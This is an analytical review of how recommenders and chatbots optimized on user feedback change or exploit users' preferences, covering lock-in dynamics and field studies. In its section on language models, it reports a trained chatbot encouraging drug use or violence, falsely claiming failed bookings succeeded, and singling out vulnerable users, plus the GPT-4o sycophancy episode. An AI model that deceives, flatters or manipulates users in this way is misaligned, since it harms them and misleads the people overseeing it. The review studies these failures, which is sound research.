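*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines whether any choice of which preferences to optimize would work in general. It extends the MDP so that a user's reward function can change from step to step, partly in response to the system's actions. A system influences the user if the reward function changes differently from how it would if the system did nothing. An objective rewards influence if all of its optimal policies influence the user.

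In one example, a user called Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, who values each later exposure at 100. To maximize the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, a system should therefore convert him if the interaction lasts at least three steps. But the original Bob would want the system never to show him such content, even if he became a believer.

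Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement they use.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's preferences at that step | Rewards influence if it pays off later |
| Final reward | Those at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | Those at the start | Can entrench early preferences, or still reward changing them |
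| Natural-shift reward | Those the user would have had without the system | Gives no credit for improving on that development, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, which must develop as they would without the system | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, without planning ahead | Allows influence that works immediately |
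| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Unambiguous desirability | All preferences the user could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

They regard recommenders trained by reinforcement learning as closest to maximizing real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. For this objective, they consider users with two possible sets of preferences and an action that permanently changes the first set into the second. They prove that influence is optimal over a sufficiently long horizon if the best average reward after the change is higher than any policy could earn without it. This holds even if there is a temporary loss at the start, just as the first eleven periods don't matter to a service that plans for decades.

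Shortening the horizon only partly solves the problem. It rules out influence that takes many steps or pays off only after many steps, but it favours clickbait, which gets more clicks now and makes users distrust the service later. A system with a longer horizon may avoid clickbait for that reason. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Using the initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises reward measured by his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him writing poetry, even though he would be miserable.

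The last objective in the table accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences that the user could come to have. It then chooses an accepted policy that can't be improved under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. This permits influence that every version of the user would approve of, but in Bob's case it permits only inaction. In the narrow-content example, if the all-varied feed counts as inaction, the feed can't change at all, because any narrow content makes it worse for someone who prefers variety.

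These small, hand-made examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that failures are common, and they don't rule out a better objective that nobody has proposed. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count.

### When users welcome the change

Many changes in taste are also good for people. If "narrow content" in the first example were a course in music theory, the numbers could be the same. Few users would choose it at first, most would come to enjoy it, and it would still score 0.20 by their original tastes. Hardly anyone would call the result manipulation. Education and therapy are valuable largely because they change how people think and what they want. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that the influence on Bob can seem desirable if the same mathematics is given a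 different story.

For this reason, Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing an incentive to change people's preferences and adding an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer removing the incentive to change preferences, because a system should not hinder someone from changing their mind after hearing a good argument. A penalty based on initial preferences instead adds an incentive to preserve them.

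A company can calculate how much of a policy's reward depends on changed tastes and use the result to decide where to look more closely. Whether the change is acceptable depends on facts that are missing from the model, such as whether users knew about it and could easily have avoided it. The company could also ask users what they think about the change itself. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't represent such preferences directly, since it scores what happens under each set of tastes but not the move from one to another.

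### Language models trained on user feedback

A chatbot can earn higher ratings by flattering people without changing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the current model talked to these users, and training then made well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely. This is a form of repeated retraining.

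Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence when users asked for its approval and rated it well for giving it. The model also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while treating the others appropriately.

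Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model replaced lying with a subtler tactic, trying to talk users out of the trip. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the harmful models and the original.

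Most of this experiment shows a model earning reward by pleasing users who do not change. The simulated users had their weaknesses before training began, and conversations lasted only one or two turns. In terms of the narrow-content example, the model gained by serving existing tastes. Ordinary retraining can find such gains because the ratings already reflect them.

In one setting, simulated users were undecided about doing something risky, such as trying cigarettes. Those who did it had a pleasant experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. The model thus influenced what users did, although Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where they might have expected more manipulation, but training was too unstable to produce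 a clear increase.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model's responses were aimed at pleasing users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said that the chatbot's memory feature had strengthened the effect.

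The company's selection process made the problem worse. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of good ratings in A/B tests, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. This was an outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' sense, since it compared deployed systems by how their own users responded. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how users' interactions change over time. These accounts show that training and selection rewarded a model for pleasing people, but they include no measurement of whether the model changed anyone.

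Longer A/B tests would help if users tired of flattery. But if flattery made people more dependent on the chatbot, flattery would do even better in a longer test, just as the narrow feed comes out ahead in the sixth-period comparison.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides evidence from people instead of simulations. Its third study, which the paper calls live, estimates the effect of a sycophantic AI after adjusting for participants' attitudes to AI, demographics and personality. The estimates below are in points on the study's response scales.

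| Participant's response | Effect of sycophancy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of being in the right | +1.06 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood of making repairs | −0.51 | 0.14 |
| Rating of response quality | +0.38 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of returning to the AI | +0.51 | 0.13 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +0.30 | 0.09 |
| Moral trust in the AI | +0.31 | 0.10 |

The flattering system got better ratings and also changed its users, who left more convinced that they were right and less inclined to make amends. They also trusted it more and were more likely to say they would come back, so a company that selected models by how many users return would probably favour it. The study measured what people intended, and it doesn't show how long the changes last or whether they make people easier to please next time.

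## How a stable policy can lock in changes it caused in users

The narrow-content example has two stable feeds, and the starting point decides which one retraining reaches. Narrow clips earn more than varied ones once about 41% of users prefer them, and a feed produces that many such users when its narrow share passes about 35%. Below that share, retraining leads to the all-varied feed, and above it to the all-narrow one. (At the threshold both kinds of clip earn the same, so that mixture is stable too, but the slightest disturbance sends retraining away from it.)

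Full retraining would immediately switch the feed to only one kind of clip. The table shows a more cautious service, which after each deployment moves its feed halfway towards showing only the kind that earned more.

| Deployment | Start at 30%: narrow share of feed | Users who prefer narrow | Start at 40%: narrow share of feed | Users who prefer narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 38% | 40% | 44% |
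| 2 | 15% | 29% | 70% | 62% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 24.5% | 85% | 71% |
| Limit | 0% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

Two services with the same users, catalogue and software can therefore end up with very different audiences because one happened to launch with a few more narrow clips.

A temporary change in what the service shows can have the same effect. Suppose tastes again close a fifth of the distance to their target each period, and a sponsor pays a service that shows only varied clips to show only narrow ones for two periods. The share of users who prefer narrow clips rises from 20% to 41.6%, just enough for narrow clips to earn more than varied ones (0.416 against 0.409). When the sponsor stops paying, retraining keeps the narrow feed, and the share continues rising to 80%. If the sponsor had paid for only one period, the share would have reached 32% and then fallen back.

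The service could reverse the change in these users by showing varied clips for five periods, which would bring the share back below the threshold, and then retraining. But it has no reason to start, because it estimates from its logs that a varied clip is worth 0.14 and a narrow one 0.80. In the models of slow environments, the effect of a past policy fades under any policy that the service then keeps. Here the effect lasts because the past policy changed which policy the service chose next.

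The convergence condition for predictors rules out this outcome because it guarantees a single stable point. If that condition fails, the distance bound of Perdomo and colleagues still limits how much the starting point can matter. Every stable model lies within $2L\varepsilon/\alpha$ of every optimal one, so two stable models are at most $4L\varepsilon/\alpha$ apart. In the example, however, the reward is linear in the narrow share, so $\alpha$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

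Whether there can be two stable shares also depends on the direction of people's reaction. If people push against the policy, so that more narrow content always makes the best narrow share smaller, there can't be two. Miller and colleagues remark, however, that many real cases are partly self-fulfilling.

### What the service's own data can show

A company tests for stability when it checks whether any other feed would do better on its data, and both stable feeds pass this test. The all-narrow feed passes by a wider margin, but only because it has changed the tastes of 60% of the users.

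This matters because researchers mostly evaluate recommenders offline, using records of past behaviour. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes this method as dominant, even though it neglects how recommendations influence what users do later. According to *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026), better data could correct for records that are sparse and biased by what the system showed, but even complete and unbiased data may miss feedback loops and long-term satisfaction. In the example, a perfect record of every user's present taste would still favour the all-narrow feed.

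Shared data sets can also favour the methods that produced them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, give the example of MovieLens, a widely used collection of film ratings from a website that recommends films by comparing users with one another. They expect new methods that also compare users to score well on this data, partly because similar methods influenced which films people saw.

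One remedy is to show some users randomly chosen items and record their reactions. *Debias Can be Unreliable* (2024) reports that such data are scarce because collecting them is expensive and can severely damage a platform's revenue. Data from random items correct for what the system chose to show, but they still measure users' tastes as they are now. With the all-narrow feed in place, showing each user a few random clips would confirm that 80% prefer narrow content.

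To detect the shift, the service needs users whose tastes it did not shape. Suppose it had kept 2% of users on the all-varied feed from the beginning. In that group, 20% would prefer narrow content, compared with 80% of other users, and a hundred people would be enough to see the difference. Each user in the group yields 0.24 less reward per clip, so keeping the group lowers total reward by about 0.6%. The comparison would understate the shift if group members picked up tastes from friends on the main feed, or if video makers had stopped producing varied clips.

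Records from before deployment are easier to get than a comparison group and would also show the original 20%. However, tastes may have changed since then for other reasons, which would also affect a comparison group but wouldn't appear in old records. Chaney and colleagues recommend that services at least log which recommender was running when a user made a choice. In a preliminary test, they also weighted recorded choices to correct for the recommender's influence, which made behaviour less uniform and recommendations more useful.

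### When enjoying something increases the appetite for it

How easily a recommender entrenches a taste depends on how exposure changes people. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user who is more likely to click on an item the more it interests her, with a probability of 50% at an interest of 0 and 73% at an interest of 1. A click raises her interest by a small amount $\delta$, and ignoring the item lowers it by $\delta$. The starting point again decides the outcome. With $\delta = 0.01$ and an item that the service keeps showing, her interest almost certainly grows without limit if it starts at 1 and falls without limit if it starts at −1.

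Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from its initial value. They prove that this happens under mild conditions, but the weaker of their two definitions includes even a user whose interest nearly always returns to the middle and very rarely strays far from it. For interest to move away permanently, their theorem requires an average outward push on both sides of the middle. In their simulation, only items with a positive $\delta$ provide one. They drew $\delta$ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so clicking reduced the user's interest in about half the items, and interest in those should hover around zero. They nevertheless claim that interest in every item goes to an extreme.

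On this account, users' reactions determine whether interest runs away, and the recommender affects how fast. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders that each picked 5 of 100 items at every step. The one that always chose the items with the largest $\delta$ changed the user fastest. The one given her exact current interests came second, followed by two bandit algorithms, which had to learn from clicks, and then random choice. Accuracy therefore sped up the change. Adding a little noise to the accurate recommender sped up the change further, because it helped the recommender find more habit-forming items. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the change.

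Steadily adding new items to the catalogue helped more. The bandit algorithms and random choice then stopped driving interests to extremes, because no single item came up often enough to have that effect. The two recommenders with perfect knowledge still drove interests to extremes at every growth rate tested.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a user's preferences and each item as arrows of length 1. How much the user likes an item, the affinity, is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. An item $q$ that she likes pulls her preferences $p$ towards it, and one that she dislikes pushes them away:

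$$p_{t+1}\ \propto\ p_t+\eta\,(p_t^{\top}q)\,q$$

If the service always recommends the same item, each step divides the tangent of the angle by $1+\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, a user's affinity for the item rises from 0.5 to 0.83 after ten recommendations and to 0.995 after thirty. Almost any item that she mildly likes can become a favourite, so a recommender that keeps repeating it soon earns close to the maximum reward. Always recommending such an item is a stable policy, because once her preferences have reached it, no other item has a higher affinity.

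If every user gets the available item closest to their taste, the tastes of users near each item all converge on it. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. Unlike with polarisation, the population as a whole may still hold many different tastes, but the variety around each item disappears.

### Narrower behaviour with unchanged tastes

Users can also start to act alike without any change in what they like. Chaney and colleagues ran a simulation in which they fixed each item's value to each user in advance. The simulated users consumed one item per round and knew nearly all of each item's value, but they favoured items near the top of the list. They chose the tenth item over the first only if it seemed more than six times as valuable. The recommender then used these choices as evidence of the users' tastes.

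The experiment compared 100 users under several standard recommenders with the same users under an ideal one that had access to all values. It measured how many items pairs of similar users had in common. When a recommender was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the level under the ideal recommender and then returned to it. When the experimenters retrained it every round, the overlap rose above that level without a matching gain in value to users. This happened for every method except random recommendation. Users whose behaviour had become more like their nearest neighbour's tended to get less value.

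In this loop, users pick items because they are near the top of the list. The recommender treats those choices as preferences and puts similar items at the top for similar users. The resulting log could look just like the mode collapse of Dean and Morgenstern, although here a better list would immediately restore the old behaviour. A company therefore can't tell from a fall in the variety of what users watch alone whether it has changed their tastes.

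### Models trained on their own output

A similar feedback loop can arise through training data even when people stay the same. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) considers an image tagger whose users post some photos with its automatic tags and others with tags they wrote themselves. The company later collects both kinds of photo to train the next version.

Suppose two thirds of the healthcare workers in some photos are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. A tagger that always chooses the most probable answer labels everyone a nurse, so the next data set contains too many nurses. A tagger that labels a random two thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors makes more mistakes but keeps the proportions the same.

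Let each round add $m$ examples with human labels and $k$ with the model's labels. Let $\delta$ now be the calibration error, the most by which a model's predictions can be more biased than its training data. If the model's bias relative to the human labels is $B$, the data set it feeds tends towards a bias of $kB/(m+k)$, because the human labels add none. The next model adds at most $\delta$. Growth must therefore stop once $B = kB/(m+k)+\delta$, which gives

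$$B=\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias never exceeds this limit if the calibration error does not increase as the data set grows. The bias can be at most twice the calibration error when the model supplies half the new labels, and at most five times when it supplies 80%.

In an image classification test where half the pictures showed dogs, the classifier behaved much like a sampler. The share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds with 80% model labels, and by 0.3 points with 50%. Its accuracy improved because the data set was growing. The distortion was larger for photos of activities in which 70% of the people were labelled female. Most of it came from the first model, which predicted "female" 90% of the time before any feedback. Sixteen rounds of feedback raised this to 97% or 95%, depending on the share of model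 labels.

For text, they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences. When the model picked words at random from the likely ones, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable sentence, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the theoretical limit, probably because the calibration error was not guaranteed to stay steady. Deliberately overfitting the model cut the final average to 0.8 but made it far worse at predicting new text.

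The same idea would remove the lock-in from the narrow-content example. If the service set the narrow share equal to the fraction of users who prefer narrow content, instead of showing only whatever earns more, the share would move to 50% from any starting point. The reward would then be 0.425 per clip, less than either stable feed earns. A service that retrained for reward would abandon this mixture, because at 50% narrow clips would earn 0.50 and varied ones 0.35.

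Taori and Hashimoto's limit depends on human labels that the model has not influenced. If people start to call the doctor a nurse because the tagger does, the $m$ human examples no longer limit the bias.

### People and language models

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models and their users influence each other in this way. A model learns opinions from people and repeats them as if it were an independent authority. People then become more confident in those opinions, and the next model learns from them. Qiu and colleagues predict that whole populations may settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

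In their mathematical version, $N-1$ people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each receives a new noisy observation in every round. The AI adds everyone's beliefs to its own, discounting their certainty by a factor $\lambda_1$, and people add the AI's belief to theirs with a discount of $\lambda_2$. Nobody realises that the AI's answer already contains their own earlier opinion, so they count the same evidence again. One trip from people to the AI and back multiplies old evidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this exceeds 1, old evidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a constant rate, and early errors never wash out. With 100 people, a factor just above 0.1 on each side is enough. (The printed theorem refers to each agent's private estimate, which always converges to the truth. It must mean the combined estimate.)

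The theorem proves that the final belief is not exactly true, but it does not prove that the error is large. For 100 people, equal discounts and a product of 1.1, the formulas imply a typical final error of about a fiftieth of the error in a single observation, because the belief averages many early observations from many people. Yet people's confidence in the belief grows without limit. A serious shared mistake would require something the model leaves out, such as a bias common to everyone's observations.

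Qiu and colleagues argue that personalised models would only shrink the echo chamber to a single user. But with one user, their condition becomes $\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$, which requires at least one side to trust the other more than itself. This is much harder to meet than the condition for many users, unless people trust a personal assistant far more than a general one.

They also ran simulations in which the language model GPT-4.1-Nano played both 100 agents and the authority they consulted. On each of four political and social topics, the agents started with divided opinions and ended close together near one extreme. The agents' instructions specified how much to trust the authority, and the agents received no new evidence. Since one model played every part, its own leanings may also have contributed to the agreement.

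Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree and measured diversity by how far apart two random concepts lay. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo.

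The more specific test used the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The trend in the main measure of diversity turned downwards at all three, although results on other measures were mixed for one of them. A second analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user, date and language. All six measures of diversity declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure was not ($p=0.07$).

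Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. A new version of a chatbot differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. People may also ask a chatbot different things without having changed their minds. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users adjust their prompts to the answers they get, so after the first message, the prompts used to evaluate a model depend partly on that model. Data on what people type therefore can't establish that their beliefs have converged.

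Later work tests parts of the loop. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which language models made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed. This supports the claim that models change people, at least in what they write with a model's help. It is less clear whether the effect survives in ordinary use. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction and found that vocabulary had become more varied, by 18.9% on one measure. However, shared four-word phrases were about a tenth more common from 2021 to 2025 than in the decade before. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that researchers adopt language models unevenly and edit the output.

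The premise that models give uniform answers is also disputed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticises a prominent study that reported uniform answers across 25 models, and argues that changing the prompt can counter this uniformity.

Even if the loop operates, it doesn't have to end in complete uniformity. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates 100 authors who write with a shared model. Diversity of style falls at first and then levels off, and it settles lower if the model keeps learning from the authors. When the model learns from each author's own writing instead of everyone's, the final diversity is about three times as high (0.171 compared with 0.057). The simulation covers only style, and authors who stay different from one another could still become more entrenched in their own views.

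### Stable policies that leave users as they were

Stability alone is no sign that a policy has changed anyone. The all-varied feed is as stable as the all-narrow one, yet it leaves tastes unchanged. Some users also resist being pushed to extremes. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues consider interests that follow

$$\mu_{t+1}=(1+k)\,\mu_t+b$$

when the service keeps showing the item. For any $k$ between −2 and 0, interest settles at $-b/k$ wherever it starts. With $k=-0.2$ it closes a fifth of the remaining distance each time, as the taste for cooking clips did under a constant feed.

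A recommender can hold a user's tastes in place even when each item alone would shift them. Dean and Morgenstern do this by choosing items at random with carefully set probabilities. Suppose a user's preferences lie between two items, at 30° from each. Always showing one item would draw her preferences all the way to it, but showing each half the time makes the pulls cancel on average. The method would fail if the items were each more than 45° from her preferences, because once she had moved far enough towards one, she would start to dislike the other and move further away from it.

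The proof that preferences stay close to their starting point requires users to become less impressionable over time. The service also has to know the initial preferences or infer them from users' reactions while those preferences are already changing. Leaving a user's preferences unchanged also gives her a lower affinity for what she sees, about 0.87, whereas repeatedly showing her a single item would bring it close to 1.

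The even mixture is performatively stable because both items suit her equally well, so a service that retrained would gain nothing by dropping either. But this is a tie, like the one at the 35% threshold. If a few chance clicks made one item look slightly better, an ordinary recommender would show only that item, and her tastes would shift toward it.

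## Whether people respond as the convergence guarantees assume

Nearly all the simulated users, applicants and followers so far reacted according to a formula that a researcher chose. The guarantees that retraining converges apply to a real service only if people's reactions meet the theorems' conditions, which are the following:

- The reaction is continuous, so a tiny change in the policy causes only a tiny change in the data.
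- The reaction is small compared with the curvature of the loss or the strength of the penalty.
- The same policy always brings about the same environment, or the effects of earlier policies at least fade.

The theorems also measure the reaction per unit of change in a model's parameters or in how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Mandal calls such assumptions hard to verify. Field studies bear on all three requirements, but most had other purposes and reported their results in other units.

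### A cutoff in Wisconsin's schools

Continuity is most doubtful where someone acts on a prediction only if it crosses a threshold, as with the school that helps a pupil whose forecast is ½ or less. Farina and Perdomo motivate their theory, which does not assume continuity, with a real case from Wisconsin's public schools. They write that the chance of graduating there has a "discontinuous jump" at the cutoff below which students get help.

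*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the state's Dropout Early Warning System. The system estimates each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time, then adds and subtracts a margin of about 0.03 to get a range. It labels the student high risk if the whole range is below 0.785, low risk if the whole range is above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. The state recommends that schools attend to high-risk students first.

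The evaluation covers about 215,000 eighth-graders in four yearly cohorts. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. These rates are weak evidence of the labels' effect, because the system gave the high-risk label to students who were less likely to graduate anyway. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues therefore compared students within 0.01 of the cutoff on either side. These students are nearly alike apart from their label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would be an effect of the label.

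| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval | Students near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both intervals include zero, so the study does not establish a jump. A 75% interval for the first effect, from 0.8 to 8.7 points, excludes zero, but that is a weak standard. The version published in 2025 still concludes that there may have been no benefit. Farina and Perdomo's formula for the jump is also wrong if read literally, because it implies that students below the cutoff graduate far more often than students above it, and the raw rates show the opposite. They presumably mean students right at the cutoff, where the estimate is 4.8 points and uncertain.

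The study doesn't establish continuity either, because it could easily have missed a real effect. It would have needed about four times as many students near the cutoff, or roughly sixteen cohorts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points. The schools may also have done little with the labels. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did.

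Even a clear jump at the cutoff would not by itself violate the theorem's assumption, which concerns the data from the whole population. Suppose a new model lowered every score by 0.01. By the table's numbers, about 940 students would move from moderate to high risk and about 1,370 from low to moderate. At the estimated effects, 75 more of the 215,000 students would graduate, raising the overall graduation rate by 0.035 percentage points. A change half as large would have about half the effect. The population responds smoothly because students' scores are spread out, although each student's response may jump.

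The graduation rate responds by roughly 0.035 per unit of score, or by about 0.1 if both effects are at the top of their intervals. Retraining that only added a constant to every score and minimised squared error would converge for any response below 1. However, the estimate covers only this kind of change to the model, and only near the model the state was using.

A real discontinuity would require many students to have the same score. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues propose a simpler system that uses only features of schools and districts, and they argue that it would direct help about as well as individual scores do. This system gives every student in a district the same score, so a tiny change in the model could move a whole district across the cutoff.

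### How far a search engine can steer clicks

A company's performative power is the most it could change its users' data, on average. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured it for web search without the search engines' help. They had in mind the European Commission's case against Google, which had moved rival shopping services down in its results and put its own in a prominent box.

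The researchers built a browser extension that could change the search results page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. From September 2023 to January 2024, it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants. The researchers removed unreliable records and each participant's first days, which left 45,625 clicks. Nearly all the clicks were on Google.

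When the extension swapped the top two results, the share of clicks on Google's original first result fell from 43% to 24%. When it swapped the first and third, that share fell by 27 percentage points. Boxes and advertisements added to the effect. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, the box alone reduced clicks on the first result by 23%. The box, advertisements and a move down by one place together reduced them by 66%.

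The 19-point fall from the first swap is a lower bound on performative power because Google could choose other arrangements with larger effects, and because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If the swap removed a click on the first result in 25% of searches and added one in 6%, the average would fall by 19 points even though the swap had affected 31% of searches.

The participants were acquaintances and other people the researchers had contacted directly, so they don't represent the public. But the Commission had reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom for a move of two places, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to this group.

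In every arrangement tested, the top result got the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to performatively stable, meaning that a search engine that ranked results by clicks would tend to keep whichever order it already had. Google's own order still showed signs of being better than the others, since its first choice got more clicks at the top than its second or third choice did when the extension moved them there.

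The experiment also showed that the response was steepest near the original ranking. A result lost 19 points when it was moved down one place, and only 8 more when it was moved down two. Testing only the two-place move would have given an average loss of 13.5 points per place, which underestimates the effect of a one-place move.

### Switching a feed on and off

The search experiment assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect how people react to later searches. That assumption is less plausible for a social media feed, where users may follow new accounts and keep seeing posts from them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in a field experiment with 4,965 active X users in the United States, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

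In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two and paid them to keep that setting for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could estimate the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives some of these effects in percentage points.

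| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Switching on moved users 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of opinions about policies and political news. It had no detectable effect on which party they identified with or on their hostility towards the other party. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than the few weeks the experiment lasted.

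If the environment depended only on the present feed, and both groups of users reacted alike, the effects in the two columns would be equal and opposite, so they would sum to zero. For Republican priorities, they sum to 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 (calculated from the published intervals and p-values). For the question on Trump, they sum to 4.5 points with a standard error of 2.7, so chance is a more plausible explanation.

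Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and users who saw them began to follow conservative activists. These users kept following the activists after switching to the chronological feed, so it showed them the activists' posts. A chronological feed always uses the same rule, but what it shows a user depends on which feeds that user had before.

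This is good evidence of memory, but not proof, because the two columns describe different people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may be easier to influence, or may have had more to learn from the algorithm. A cleaner test would switch the algorithm on and then off for users of the chronological feed, and compare them with similar users who had never left that feed.

If influence lasts in this way, experiments that only switch an algorithm off can't show that it has no influence. During the 2020 election, a large study on Facebook and Instagram replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues also found no detectable effect when they switched X's algorithm off, but switching it on had an effect.

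The models of slow environments allow memory as long as it fades, and seven weeks is too short to tell whether it does. If an effect faded at a constant rate and 90% of it remained after seven weeks, about 98.5% would remain from one week to the next. By Rank and colleagues' bound, a weekly influence that looked harmless could then build up to 67 times its size.

Wisconsin's schools have a different kind of delay, because the state has to wait until students should have graduated before it can use their data for training. It trained its 2020–21 eighth-grade model on data from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Any effect of a label therefore reaches the training data only about five years later, after the state has replaced the model several times.

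### Why an experiment gives only a lower bound

Because sensitivity is a maximum over all pairs of models, an experiment that compares two of them shows only that

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big)}{\|\theta-\theta'\|}\ \ge\ \frac{\big|\bar y-\bar y'\big|}{\|\theta-\theta'\|}$$

where $\bar y$ and $\bar y'$ are the average outcomes under the two models. The true sensitivity can be much higher. For example, let $\theta$ be the share of political clips in a feed, and suppose that viewers' average interest in politics, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.30 at $\theta=0.2$, 0.33 at $\theta=0.5$ and 0.63 at $\theta=0.6$.

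| Feeds compared | Change in average interest | Change in θ | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 3 |

If the loss has $\alpha=\beta$, the convergence theorem for predictors requires a sensitivity below 1. A company that compared only the first pair, or only the second, might conclude that the condition holds. The third pair shows that it doesn't. An experiment can therefore refute the condition but never confirm it, unless the company has some other reason to rule out steeper responses between the models it tested. (Even after a refutation, retraining might still converge.)

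Averages can hide further changes. Suppose all viewers start with an interest of 0.5, and a new feed raises it to 0.8 for half of them and lowers it to 0.2 for the other half. The average stays at 0.5, but the Wasserstein distance between the distributions before and after is 0.3. In the X experiment, the averages also include participants who didn't keep to their assigned feed. About 15% did not report keeping to it always or most of the time, so the reported effects probably understate the feeds' effect on people who use them.

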